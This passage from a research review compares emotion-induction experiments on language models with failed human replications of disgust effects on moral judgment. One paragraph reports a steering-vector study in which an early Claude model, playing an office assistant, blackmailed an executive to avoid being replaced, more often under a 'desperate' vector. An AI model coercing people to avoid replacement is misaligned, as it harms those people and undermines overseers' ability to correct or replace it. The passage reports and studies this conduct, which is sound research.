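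Other experimenters put emotional text in front of an unrelated question, as Shaw and colleagues did with their foul smells and picnics. An early example is *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023), in which Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues gave an anxiety questionnaire to twelve models and kept the six that answered consistently, including GPT-4 and Claude-1. They then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write short passages about things that made them anxious, and neutral passages about facts. All six models scored higher for anxiety when the questionnaire followed an anxious passage than when it followed a neutral one.

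The same passages also preceded questions that test for social bias. One question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a cab and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The unbiased answer is that nobody can tell. In a regression that controlled for anxiety scores, anxious and neutral passages each roughly doubled the odds of a biased answer compared with no passage, and the two effects were indistinguishable. Higher anxiety scores were associated with somewhat more bias (p = 0.02), though not in GPT-4 or Claude-1, which may have seen the test questions during training. Much of the effect therefore came from having any passage at all, and without the neutral passages for comparison, all of it would have looked like an effect of anxiety.

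This method is the closest to how laboratories usually induce incidental emotion, but a passage of text works differently from a smell. The passage is still in the model's context when it answers, and may serve as a cue about the kind of conversation taking place. The closest human equivalent is inducing emotion through reading or imagining, and in pooled human experiments, disgust that is only imagined has an effect close to zero.

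### Outrage at an unfair split

Liu and colleagues wanted an integral emotion, meaning one that arises from the task itself, so they used a game about fairness. One player divides 30 points with another, either equally or keeping up to 20. An observer, who has 10 points, can accept the split or spend between 0 and 9 points to reduce the divider's earnings to nothing. The observer rates how pleasant and how intense their feelings are, from −100 to 100, before and after deciding.

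The study had 1,159 human participants and 4,068 "agents". The agents were four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1), each playing 1,017 characters based on the age, gender and questionnaire scores of real participants. They are better thought of as four models given many character descriptions than as thousands of independent subjects.

All four models punished more often than people did. Their punishment rates jumped once a split was even slightly unequal and then stayed flat, whereas people punished more as the split became more unfair and less as punishing became more expensive. Three of the models also showed a stronger link between negative feeling and punishment than people did. The correlation between pleasantness and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.44 for DeepSeek-V3, compared with −0.19 for people and −0.10 for GPT-3.5.

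To test whether emotion causes punishment, Liu and colleagues removed the request to report feelings. Both people and models then punished less, and every model except o3-mini showed a larger drop than people did. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions may pass through an intermediate emotional state, and that the experiment rules out the possibility that the models merely reproduce patterns from training text. The second conclusion goes too far, because if training text links outrage with punishment, that link alone could produce the result. The request brings up emotion, and the model's answer adds a displeasure rating that can affect its decision.

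Liu and colleagues added a control in which human participants solved a small maths problem on the same kind of grid. Those who reported emotions punished more than those who did the maths, but the difference was small (d = 0.19). The test's degrees of freedom imply 1,420 data points from 142 people, so the analysis seems to have treated repeated observations of one person as independent, which exaggerates the certainty. The models had no maths control. A cost of 9 points also didn't mean the same to people as to models, although people had little at stake, at 0.01 yuan a point.

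### Changing the model's internal state

A third approach changes the model's internal activity instead of the prompt. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a pattern in these numbers associated with an emotion, then add that pattern, called a steering vector, to the activations as the model runs.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) derives vectors for 171 emotions from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, each with a character who feels it. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns that were prominent in neutral text. The resulting vectors responded to meaning as well as to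 emotion words. For instance, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "terrified" vector became more active if the dose was dangerous.

Adding the vectors changed what the model did. In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers used its choices to score each activity, much as chess ratings are calculated from games. Formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. In another experiment, an early version of the model played an office assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so 22% of the time with no vector added, more often with the "desperate" vector and less often with "calm".

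In the first experiment, the researchers added the vector only at the words that described an activity, which resembles making the activity seem pleasant or unpleasant. In the blackmail test, they added it throughout, which is more like a mood. An evaluator who wants to imitate the smell of the bin should likewise add a "disgusted" vector throughout and have the model rate stories whose wording has not changed.

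The actor's emotion is harder to separate from the judge's in a model than in a laboratory. The vectors come from stories about characters, and the model uses much the same patterns for whoever is speaking, whether the user, the assistant or a person in a story. It has separate patterns for the emotion of the other speaker in a conversation. The model seems to retrieve an emotion from earlier text when it becomes relevant, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state that belongs to the assistant. They call the effects "functional emotions" and stress that these do not imply that the model feels anything.

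Hong (2026) repeated the first part of the work on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that reacted most strongly in Saim and Jiang's test, and 9 of 11 checks succeeded. But steering behaved differently in Llama, so results from Claude may not carry over to other models.

A vector may also not do what its name suggests. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) compared a vector for Kantian ethics, which is based on duties, with one for utilitarian ethics, which is based on consequences. The two were interchangeable on moral dilemmas, which implies that each controlled something they had in common. A "disgust" vector might likewise work through general unpleasantness. Comparing it with a "sadness" vector of the same strength would help show whether disgust in particular matters, just as psychologists compare disgusted volunteers with sad ones.

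The table pairs each manipulation with the human experiment it most resembles. It pairs a vector applied at particular words with Wheatley and Haidt's hypnosis experiment, because the experimenters there also attached a reaction to a word and hid its source.

| What the experimenter does to the model | Nearest human experiment | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the actor an emotion (Saim and Jiang) | An actor smiles, grimaces or enjoys revenge (Ames and Johar; Dyduch-Hazar and Gollwitzer) | Human studies often ask about the person as well as the act |
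| Tells the model "you are angry" | Calm volunteers answer as an angry person would | Shows beliefs about anger, in people and models alike |
| Puts emotional text before an unrelated task (Coda-Forno and colleagues) | Volunteers read or imagine something upsetting, then judge an unrelated case | The text stays in view and may act as a hint; no known feeling |
| Asks for a report of feelings about the act (Liu and colleagues) | The same request in the same game | A reported number need not reflect a feeling; the model pays no real cost |
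| Adds an emotion vector at particular words (Sofroniew and colleagues) | Hypnosis that attaches disgust to an ordinary word | The vector may carry more than the named emotion |
| Adds an emotion vector throughout (Sofroniew and colleagues) | A foul smell or another source of incidental emotion | The same vector also represents characters' emotions; no known feeling |

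## Did the experiments on disgust and moral judgment replicate?

The experiments mostly did not replicate. Researchers who repeated the best-known ones with larger samples found effects close to zero where the originals had reported large ones. But nobody seems to have repeated the hypnosis experiments, and the existing replications leave room for a small effect. Both facts matter to anyone using one of these results as a reference finding, a published result about people that serves as the standard for a model.

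### Hypnosis

Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, began with 64 people who had responded strongly to hypnosis in a screening session. The researchers told them under hypnosis that they would feel a brief pang of disgust when they read a particular word, and that they would forget this instruction. The word was "take" for half of the groups and "often" for the rest. The participants then read six stories of wrongdoing, three containing their own word and three containing the other. In one story, a congressman who campaigns against corruption either "will take bribes from" the tobacco lobby or "is often bribed by" it, so both versions describe the same act.

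Participants marked how wrong each act was on a line, and the researchers converted the marks to a scale of 0 to 100. The average was 73.9 with the disgust word and 64.7 without it. These averages exclude 19 people who remembered the instruction. The effect varied a lot between stories. The word raised ratings by 24 points for sex between second cousins but did not raise them for eating one's dead dog.

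A second experiment, with 63 people after exclusions, found a smaller effect of 3.8 points. The difference was not significant in the standard test (p = 0.09) but was significant in a test based on ranks, which outliers affect less. A clearer result, which Wheatley and Haidt had not predicted, involved Dan, the student representative who only picks discussion topics. His ratings averaged 2.7 without the disgust word and 14.0 with it. One participant wrote, "It just seems like he's up to something." But an average of 14 means that fewer than three in ten of these readers can have put Dan past the midpoint of the line.

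Wheatley and Haidt acknowledged that they had not tested whether sadness, anger or a headache would have the same effect. No direct replication appears to exist, perhaps because it would require screening several large classes for people who are easy to hypnotise. So the published result that makes Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour look human comes from 108 people in two experiments by one team, and the effect in the second was less than half as large as in the first.

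### Smells, memories and film clips

Schnall, Haidt, Clore and Jordan (2008) looked for the same effect without hypnosis. In four experiments, they induced disgust with a foul-smelling spray, a filthy desk, the memory of a disgusting experience and a disgusting film clip. Disgust made moral judgments harsher among people who scored high on "private body consciousness", a questionnaire measure of how much attention people pay to their bodily sensations. The disgusting clip also led to harsher judgments than a sad clip did, which suggested that the effect was specific to disgust.

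If disgust affects moral judgment only in people who notice their bodily sensations, a replication that looks only at the average could miss the effect. Johnson, Wortman and colleagues (2016) tested this possibility in *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*, which reports two studies with 1,412 participants in total. Disgust did not make judgments harsher overall, and neither bodily sensitivity nor, in the second study, the accessibility of people's moods changed that result. They concluded that their data do not support large effects, not that there is no effect.

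The effect of recalled disgust also failed to replicate, although the evidence is harder to interpret. Sato and Sugiura (2014) had 78 Japanese students write about either a disgusting experience or an ordinary class, and found a large difference in moral judgment (d = 0.88). Matsuo, Mukai and Taknaka (2023), in *The null effect of recalling an experience to elicit disgust*, repeated the procedure online with 498 adults and found effects between −0.05 and 0.03 for four kinds of judgment. But at the end of the survey, those who had written about something revolting rated their disgust at 3.72 out of 7, no higher than the 3.87 reported by those who had written about their day at home. The task may have caused disgust that had faded by then, because the question came after all the moral judgments, as it had in the original study. Either way, the result is better evidence against the writing task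 than against an influence of disgust on moral judgment.

In the newest experiment, *Scents of right and wrong* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 36 Chinese undergraduates judged the same six acts on three occasions, two weeks apart, each time next to an open bottle of strawberry essence, fishy essence or water. They judged acts of harm, such as stepping on a kitten's tail, more harshly with the fishy smell than with the strawberry one. Their judgments of impure acts, such as drinking urine, did not change. An influential theory predicts the reverse, because it ties disgust to purity.

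This study used a new design rather than replicating an earlier experiment, and it gives only weak support to the older findings. A difference between the fish and strawberry smells could mean that fish made people harsher or that strawberry made them milder. In a second study with 93 children aged 3 to 6, the smells affected only those aged 4 to 5. That pattern could reflect a real but selective effect, or it could be chance, since the studies were small and compared several smells, ages and kinds of act.

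### Cleanliness

If disgust makes people harsher, feeling clean might make them more lenient. Schnall, Benton and Harvey (2008) tested this in two experiments at the University of Plymouth in England. In the first, 40 students unscrambled sentences that contained either neutral words or words about cleanliness. They then rated six acts, such as falsifying a résumé and keeping the money from a lost wallet. Those who had seen the cleanliness words gave milder ratings (d = −0.60), although the 95% confidence interval (−1.23 to 0.04) just included zero. In the second experiment, 43 students watched a disgusting clip from the film *Trainspotting*, and about half washed their hands before judging the acts. The hand-washers were more lenient (d = −0.85, interval −1.47 to −0.22).

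Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014), in *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?*, repeated both experiments at Michigan State University with Schnall's materials, and registered their plans before collecting data. Landy and Goodwin cite this work as a direct replication on hand-washing. The cleanliness words had an effect of −0.01 among 208 students (interval −0.28 to 0.26). Hand-washing had an effect of 0.01 among 126 students (−0.34 to 0.36). The most visible change in procedure was that the sink was outside the room where students made their judgments, not inside it as in Plymouth. It is hard to see why that would remove the effect of washing, since both groups in Plymouth sat in the room with the sink.

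Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan also compared their results with the effect size that the Plymouth experiments would have had a one-in-three chance of detecting. That is about half a standard deviation for both experiments, and both new estimates were significantly smaller. So if cleanliness has an effect, samples of 40 were too small to study it.

Other attempts had more mixed results. Two groups that repeated the word experiment reported milder ratings after cleanliness words, with effects of 0.47 and 0.48. One of these attempts had 60 participants, and its interval again just included zero. But in *Out, Damned Spot*, Earp, Everett and colleagues could not reproduce the related "Macbeth effect", in which a threat to people's moral purity makes them want to clean themselves.

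### The dispute over the ceiling

In *Clean Data*, a commentary published alongside a reply from the replicators, Schnall objected that a ceiling effect made the Michigan results uninformative. A ceiling effect occurs when so many people choose the top of a scale that the scale can't show differences among them. For example, someone might choose 9 out of 9 whether they felt horror or only strong disapproval.

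The Michigan students were more severe than the Plymouth students even without cleanliness words or hand-washing. In the comparison group of the first experiment, 38% of their ratings were at the top of the scale, against 28% in Plymouth. In the second experiment, the figures were 44% and 28%. Across 24 results for individual stories, 12 from each site, Schnall found that cleanliness had less effect on stories with more top ratings (r = −0.50). Schnall concluded that the replications "allow no conclusions about the reproducibility of the original findings".

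In their reply, *Hunting for Artifacts*, Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan pointed out that women had judged the acts more harshly than men in both replications (d = 0.41 and 0.69), so the ratings could show a difference between groups. They also pointed to the story about using a kitten for sexual arousal, the only one with a significant effect in the first Plymouth experiment. In the comparison group, 70% had given it the top rating in Plymouth, compared with 56% in Michigan, so if a ceiling hid the effect in Michigan, it should also have hidden it in Plymouth.

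Yarkoni (2014), in *There is no ceiling effect in Johnson, Cheung, & Donnellan (2014)*, a blog post, examined Schnall's analysis itself. Schnall had measured the effect on each story as

$$\frac{M_{\text{neutral}} - M_{\text{clean}}}{M_{\text{neutral}} + M_{\text{clean}}},$$

where the two $M$s are the mean ratings in the neutral and cleanliness groups. This number shrinks as ratings rise, whether or not there is a ceiling. A gap of 0.2 gives 0.08 if the means are 1.4 and 1.2, but only 0.02 if they are 4.2 and 4.0. Stories with many top ratings have high means, so some of the correlation is an artefact of the formula. Yarkoni also noticed two stories in the Michigan data that were nowhere near the ceiling. They showed no effect there, although the same stories had shown some of the strongest effects in Plymouth.

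Schnall is right that the Michigan ratings were higher and that top ratings make a test less sensitive. Yarkoni accepts that some compression is possible and that it could make an effect look smaller. What matters is how much smaller. Suppose, to be generous to the objection, that ratings at the top of the scale cannot move at all. In the first experiment, 72% of the Plymouth ratings could move and 62% of the Michigan ratings could. An effect of 0.60 should then shrink to about

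$$0.60 \times \frac{62}{72} \approx 0.52,$$

and by the same reasoning the hand-washing effect should shrink from 0.85 to about 0.66. Both figures are far outside the Michigan intervals. The calculation is rough, because a ceiling also reduces the standard deviation, but that would make the expected d larger and the objection weaker.

The reply has its own weaknesses. The difference between men and women was fairly large, so it shows only that the scale could detect an effect of that size, not a small one. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan also found no effect of cleanliness after removing every top rating, but removing those ratings could hide the effect. If washing lowers someone's rating from 7, the top of the scale in that experiment, to 6, that person stays in the analysis with a high score, whereas a similar person who did not wash is dropped. This raises the hand-washers' average.

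In a further experiment, Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan repeated the word task online with 736 students and found an effect of −0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.10. They also checked Schnall's suggestion that Midwestern students might be more conservative. Conservative students did judge more harshly, but cleanliness affected them no more or less than other students, and liberals outnumbered conservatives in the sample. Schnall did not accept the online version as a direct replication, because nobody can tell whether people at home concentrate on the word task.

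Huang (2014), in a paper also called *Does cleanliness influence moral judgments?*, suggested nearly the opposite: the words work only on people who pay them little attention, because people who think about the words can resist their influence. Huang got the idea from searching the Michigan data, where the 57 students who had been least accurate on the word task showed an effect of −0.41, with an interval that included zero. Huang then tested it on new participants. In an online experiment with 214 people, the cleanliness words led to milder judgments among those who finished faster than average. In two more, with 440 and 436 people, the words had this effect on participants told to rush, but not on those told to do their best.

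These experiments are larger than the Plymouth ones and deserve some weight. But they would support only an effect of words that people skim, rather than a general effect of feeling clean. They also do not explain why washing one's hands, which nobody could fail to notice, made people more lenient in Plymouth but not in Michigan.

### A bitter drink

Taste seemed the most promising remaining way to produce the disgust effect, since Landy and Goodwin had found the largest effects for tastes and smells. Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011) reported the most striking result. They gave 57 people a drink of Swedish Bitters (a herbal digestive aid), fruit punch or water, and asked them to judge the six stories from Wheatley and Haidt's first experiment. After excluding three people who had guessed the hypothesis, they found that those who drank the bitters judged the stories much more harshly than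 those who drank water (d = 1.09) or punch (d = 1.22). The difference from water was about 17 points out of 100, but only 15 people had drunk the bitters.

*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) combined 11 direct replications from eight universities in the United States and Europe, with 1,137 participants. Supervised students ran the experiments after reviewers had checked each team's materials and a video of its procedure. The bitters disgusted people, who rated them 5.8 out of 7 for disgust, compared with 1.4 for water and 2.0 for punch.

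Moral judgments hardly changed. The average wrongness rating was 70.7 after bitters, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after punch. The pooled effect of bitters compared with water was 0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.26. Compared with punch, it was −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.09), so people who drank the bitters were very slightly more lenient. Results varied little more between sites than chance would produce. Ghelfi and colleagues also used an equivalence test to check whether each difference was smaller than a margin fixed in advance. Both were, with a margin of 0.30 in either direction. The published abstract of *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* concludes that there is "little to no support" for the idea that a disgusting taste makes moral judgments harsher.

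One analysis did go the predicted way. Ghelfi and colleagues fitted a regression to the individual ratings, and the term for bitters against water was positive and significant, at 3.3 points with a standard error of 1.4. But this number is not the gap between the two groups. Because of the way the model codes the three drinks, the term equals

$$2\,(\bar{m} - m_{\text{water}}),$$

where $\bar{m}$ is the average of the three group means. It therefore compares water with the two flavoured drinks together, and the punch counts for as much as the bitters. The gap that the same model implies between bitters and water is about 2.3 points, and the punch comes out slightly above the bitters. Ghelfi and colleagues suggest that any effect might come from drinking something with a flavour. That reading fits the numbers better than disgust does.

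They also looked separately at people who had not guessed that the drink might affect their answers. Schwarz's feelings-as-information theory predicts a stronger effect among these people, because they have less reason to discount the feeling. They judged more harshly after bitters than after water, at 72.4 against 67.9 (p = 0.018), but those who drank punch were about as harsh, at 72.2. By the model's estimates, 61% of those who drank bitters suspected at least part of the hypothesis, compared with 39% of those who drank water. Leaving these people out therefore removes a larger share of the bitters group, and the people who remain in the two groups may differ in more than their drink.

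Eskine and colleagues had reported that the effect was strongest in political conservatives. Among 19 conservatives, bitters had an effect of 2.21 compared with the other two drinks, whereas the effect among liberals was 0.74 and not significant. They did not report a test of whether the two groups differed from each other. These are the pooled results of the replications:

| Participants | Bitters compared with water (95% interval) | Bitters compared with punch (95% interval) |
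|---|---|---|
| All (1,137 people, 11 studies) | 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.26) | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.09) |
| Conservatives (142 people, 5 studies) | 0.21 (−0.58 to 1.00) | −0.46 (−1.08 to 0.15) |
| Liberals (635 people, 9 studies) | 0.02 (−0.28 to 0.33) | −0.11 (−0.30 to 0.09) |

The replications found no evidence that conservatives are especially sensitive, but they included so few conservatives that the intervals for this group are very wide. The data exclude an effect of 2.21 but few other effect sizes.

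For each of the 11 studies, Ghelfi and colleagues also calculated four kinds of Bayes factor, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Three kinds counted against a successful replication in most studies. The fourth pools each new study with the original one, and it favoured an effect in four studies when bitters were compared with water. Three of those four had fewer than 60 participants, so the very large original effect probably dominated the pooled result.

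A Bayes factor in favour of "no effect" depends on what the alternative hypothesis predicts. In one of these tests, the alternative gives a 50% chance that the effect is larger than 1 in either direction. A true effect of 0.1 would therefore fit "no effect" much better than that alternative. This makes the Bayes factors strong evidence against effects as large as the one Eskine and colleagues reported, but weak evidence against small ones.

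The replications could have underestimated a real effect because unreliable measurement adds noise, which shrinks d. People's ratings of the six stories were not closely correlated, with a reliability of 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The standard correction for this would raise an effect of 0.10 to about 0.14, which is still small.

### Disgust or discomfort?

A disgusting drink or smell also causes general discomfort. To separate the two, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had 77 students put one gloved hand in lukewarm water, ice water, or a mixture of soup, beans and fried gluten that the researchers said was vomit. The students judged short descriptions of wrongdoing while the hand was still immersed, so the feeling had no time to fade.

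Ice water had a larger effect than the imitation vomit. For moderate offences, such as lying to a good friend, combined ratings of how wrong and how negative each act was averaged 3.42 out of 7 with lukewarm water, 3.62 with the vomit and 4.08 with ice water. Only the difference between ice water and lukewarm water was clearly significant. Compared with lukewarm water, the effect size (d) was about 0.2 for the vomit and 0.7 for ice water, but neither estimate is precise because each group had roughly 26 people.

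The ice water had also produced more discomfort than the vomit had produced disgust. In a second experiment with 61 students, Olatunji and colleagues removed the gloves, which brought the two feelings closer in strength. Ratings of wrongness did not differ between the groups, but students with a hand in the vomit recommended more punishment for impure acts, such as urinating on someone's car door handle, than for other offences. Those with a hand in ice water did the opposite. However, the vomit group did not differ significantly from the lukewarm group in this respect.

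The effect of discomfort disappeared in the second experiment, so the experiments do not show that discomfort makes people harsher. But they reveal a problem with interpreting earlier work, because Olatunji and colleagues note that in the studies where disgust had a stronger effect than sadness, the disgust was also more intense. A very disgusting film clip may affect people more than a slightly sad one, even if disgust has no special connection with morality.

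### Neutral acts and people's own conduct

Dan's story raised the possibility that disgust can make an innocent act seem wrong. The two experiments in *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* found no such effect, and the larger one had about eight times as many participants as Wheatley and Haidt's second experiment. This makes it less likely that disgust in general leads people to condemn neutral acts, but it does not directly contradict the hypnosis result, which depended on people being unable to remember the source of their feeling.

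Researchers have also tested whether disgust changes how people behave. Winterich, Mittal and Morales (2014) reported that disgusted people act less ethically. Kugler, Noussair and Hatch (2020), in *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?*, repeated three of those studies with 1,239 participants. They used three ways of inducing disgust and three measures of unethical behaviour, and found no effect in any of the studies. Because the studies measured conduct, they provide little evidence about how harshly people judge others. But they make it harder to blame failed replications on one weak method of inducing disgust or one insensitive rating scale.

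### What the replications rule out

An experiment that finds no effect doesn't show that none exists, since it may rule out a large effect but not a small one. For the experiments with direct replications, the confidence intervals show which effect sizes can be ruled out. The table's last column gives the absolute size of the largest effect in the predicted direction that is still inside the replication's 95% interval.

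| Comparison | Original d (participants) | Replication d (participants) | Largest predicted effect still compatible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanliness words or neutral words | −0.60 (40) | −0.01 (208) | 0.28 |
| The same, online | −0.60 (40) | −0.05 (736) | 0.19 |
| Hand-washing or none | −0.85 (43) | 0.01 (126) | 0.34 |
| Bitters or water | 1.09 (54 in three groups) | 0.10 (1,137 in three groups) | 0.26 |
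| Bitters or punch | 1.22 (54 in three groups) | −0.05 (1,137 in three groups) | 0.09 |

The replications rule out effects as large as the original estimates, at least for these procedures and mostly student samples. In every row, the largest effect compatible with the replication data is less than half the original estimate. The ceiling objection does not explain the failure to replicate the cleanliness results, and it does not apply to the bitter drink, where average ratings were about 70 out of 100.

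An effect of 0.1 or 0.2 remains possible in most of these comparisons, but the upper limit for bitters against punch is 0.09. Punch is arguably a better control than water, because it has a flavour but isn't disgusting. For a disgusting taste to have an effect of 0.2 compared with water, the sweet punch would also have to make people judge more harshly.

No experiment, including these, can show that an effect is exactly zero. It can only show that the effect is smaller than some margin, which was 0.30 for the bitter drink. Ruling out an effect as small as 0.1 would require a much narrower margin and many more participants. After their own null results, Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan advised future researchers to plan for effects of 0.10 or smaller.

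## What does the pooled evidence on disgust show, and why is it disputed?

An effect of about 0.1 is too small for an ordinary laboratory experiment to detect. Landy and Goodwin calculate that an experimenter would need 2,598 participants, split between two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11. The largest of the 50 experiments they pooled had 375 participants, and the median was 74. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate, can detect much smaller effects than a single experiment can. But its result depends on which studies the analysts include and whether they can find unpublished ones.

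### How Landy and Goodwin pooled the experiments

Landy and Goodwin searched four databases for work on disgust and moral judgment, then checked the papers it cited and the papers that cited it. They also asked the researchers who ran each published study for unpublished data, and posted requests on academic mailing lists. A study qualified if the experimenters had induced disgust that seemed unrelated to the moral question and had measured a moral judgment or a morally relevant action, such as punishing someone in an economic game. They found 51 such studies with 5,102 participants. One covered only neutral acts, which left 50 that tested the amplification effect.

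They calculated one d for each study, with a positive sign if disgusted people judged more harshly, and then took a weighted average,

$$\bar d = \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{v_i + \tau^2}.$$

Here $v_i$ is the sampling variance of study $i$, which is small for large studies, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true effect between studies. Large studies therefore get more weight, but this advantage is smaller when the true effect varies.

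These are the main results:

| Effects included | Number | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests of amplification | 50 | 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.19 |
| Published | 31 | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| Unpublished | 19 | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.16 |
| Published, after a correction for missing studies | 31 + 10 imputed | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.10 |
| Disgust from taste or smell | 8 | 0.37 | 0.15 to 0.60 |
| Disgust from sights | 35 | 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.22 |
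| Imagined or recalled disgust | 17 | 0.04 | −0.09 to 0.17 |
| Other methods, such as hypnosis and sounds | 13 | 0.01 | −0.15 to 0.16 |
| Judgments of neutral acts | 13 | 0.21 | 0.05 to 0.37 |

The 50 effects varied nearly three times as much as chance alone would produce. So 0.11 is an average over experiments whose true effects differ, and its interval does not show where the effect in a new experiment would fall.

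The average also depends on debatable choices about which studies to include. The two largest effects, 1.34 and 1.44, come from a single paper in which 75 people decided whether to reject unfair offers of money. Without the three studies of economic games, the average falls to 0.08.

Landy and Goodwin also lowered the average by keeping two experiments by Zhong, Strejcek and Sivanathan that compared disgust with cleanliness. These had 459 participants and effects of −0.20 and −0.37. Landy and Goodwin left out experiments that compared only cleanliness with a neutral condition, partly because people who feel clean may judge others more harshly. If feeling clean does make people harsher, the two results they kept may reflect cleanliness more than disgust. Weighted simply by sample size, the average effect is small whether the two are included (0.11 across all 50 effects) or excluded (0.15 across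 the other 48).

### Missing studies

If journals favoured positive findings, we would expect this gap between published and unpublished results. In an experiment with 74 people, an observed effect has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.11, only about 8% of such experiments would get a significant result, and significant results in the expected direction would overestimate the effect at least fourfold.

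The unpublished average of 0.03 is valuable because it comes from real data rather than a statistical estimate of what is missing. Failure to induce disgust can't easily explain the low average, since most of these studies confirmed that their methods caused disgust. But 43% of the unpublished participants were in three studies by a team that included Goodwin. Weighted by sample size, the unpublished effects average 0.01 with those studies and 0.09 without them. This doesn't justify discarding the studies, but it makes the contrast with published work, which was already not quite significant (p = 0.09), less secure.

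Landy and Goodwin also checked the 31 published effects for signs of missing studies. They drew a funnel plot, which plots each study's effect size horizontally and its precision vertically. Precise studies appear near the top, close to the average, while imprecise ones scatter more widely below and should fall about equally to the left and right by chance. A gap at the bottom left suggests that small studies with weak or negative results were never published. In this plot, the imprecise studies were mostly on the right.

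Egger's test measures this lopsidedness by fitting the line

$$\frac{d_i}{SE_i} = a + b\,\frac{1}{SE_i},$$

where $SE_i$ is the standard error of study $i$. Multiplying both sides by $SE_i$ gives

$$d_i = b + a \, SE_i,$$

so $a$ measures how much the effect grows as studies become less precise. It should be close to zero if the funnel is symmetrical. Landy and Goodwin found that $a$ was 1.15 (p = 0.003). An experiment with two equal groups has a standard error of about 0.32 if it has 40 participants and 0.10 if it has 400, so the line predicts an effect about 0.25 larger in the smaller experiment.

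They then used a method called trim-and-fill to estimate what the average would be if the funnel were symmetrical. The method removes the most extreme small studies on the right until the rest look balanced, and takes the centre of what remains. It then restores the removed studies and adds an invented mirror image of each on the left. Here it added 10 invented studies to the 31 real ones, and the average fell to −0.01. The paper's abstract gives this figure after the overall estimate of 0.11, but the correction used only published studies, so the figure should be compared with 0.17.

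Statisticians now regard trim-and-fill as a weak method. It works best when the missing studies are those with the lowest effects. But researchers and journals tend to select for statistical significance, and then trim-and-fill usually corrects too little. Landy and Goodwin cite a blog post by Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson that criticises the method for this, and in response chose a version that adds more studies and so makes a larger correction.

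Trim-and-fill can also correct too much, because a funnel may be lopsided for reasons other than publication bias. Suppose that small laboratory studies use strong smells, large online studies use weak pictures, and smells have more influence. The small studies will then show larger effects even if every result is published, and trim-and-fill will add estimates for studies that were never run. The two cleanliness comparisons may have made the funnel more lopsided here, because both had negative effects and one was the largest published study.

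There are newer corrections for publication bias, but nobody appears to have published a reanalysis of these data using them. Selection models estimate how much more often significant results are published than nonsignificant ones, and adjust the average effect accordingly. PET-PEESE starts from a line like Egger's and extends it to a standard error of zero, which gives the effect expected in an infinitely large study. Like trim-and-fill, it would have difficulty separating publication bias from real differences between small and large studies.

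The corrected estimate is therefore a reason to distrust the published average, but it does not show that the effect is zero. Even if the correction method were sound, the estimate's interval would still include an effect of 0.10.

### Taste, smell and imagination

Landy and Goodwin expected tastes and smells to have the strongest influence, because one theory holds that disgust evolved from the rejection of bitter substances. The estimate of 0.37 seems to support this, but it is based on eight effects from only four studies with 286 participants. Each study contributed one effect for impure acts and one for other wrongs.

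The bitter-drink experiment, which failed to replicate, produced the two largest effects, 1.01 and 1.18. The other six effects average about 0.22, weighted by sample size. Nearly all of that average comes from the foul-smelling spray that Schnall and her coauthors used in 2008. Ugazio, Lamm and Singer also used a spray and found effects of 0.10 and 0.03.

The differences between methods are uncertain. They were significant when Landy and Goodwin counted impure acts and other wrongs separately (p = 0.04), but not when they counted each study once (p = 0.09). The average effect of disgust was about the same for impure acts (0.10) as for other wrongs (0.11), although some theories predict that disgust has a special influence on judgments of purity.

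The figure of 0.04 for imagined and recalled disgust matters most for evaluating language models, because it gives little reason to expect a human-like model to judge an unrelated act more harshly after reading about something disgusting.

### Neutral acts

The estimated effect of disgust is larger for neutral acts than for wrongdoing, which is odd. If disgust can make an innocent act seem wrong, it should also be able to make a wrong act seem worse.

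A few studies account for much of the result. Three of the 13 effects are above 0.7. One comes from the hypnosis experiment that included Dan, the student representative, and two come from the paper on unfair offers. The remaining ten average 0.12 when weighted by sample size. The largest of those, 0.41, comes from an unpublished study by Lindeman in which 218 people judged fictional characters in a room with a bad smell. The check on whether the smell had disgusted them seems to have largely failed. Excluding that study as well lowers the average to 0.07.

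Publication bias may again have inflated the estimate. The six published effects average 0.33 and the seven unpublished ones 0.14, but with so few studies the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Disgust or disapproval?

Many methods of inducing disgust may also provoke moral disapproval. Several experimenters showed people the *Trainspotting* scene where an addict reaches into a filthy toilet to get his drugs back. Viewers may disapprove of the addict as well as feel disgusted by the toilet. People who have to work at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter for not cleaning it. If participants in either kind of experiment then judge a shoplifter harshly, they may be carrying over their disapproval rather than their disgust.

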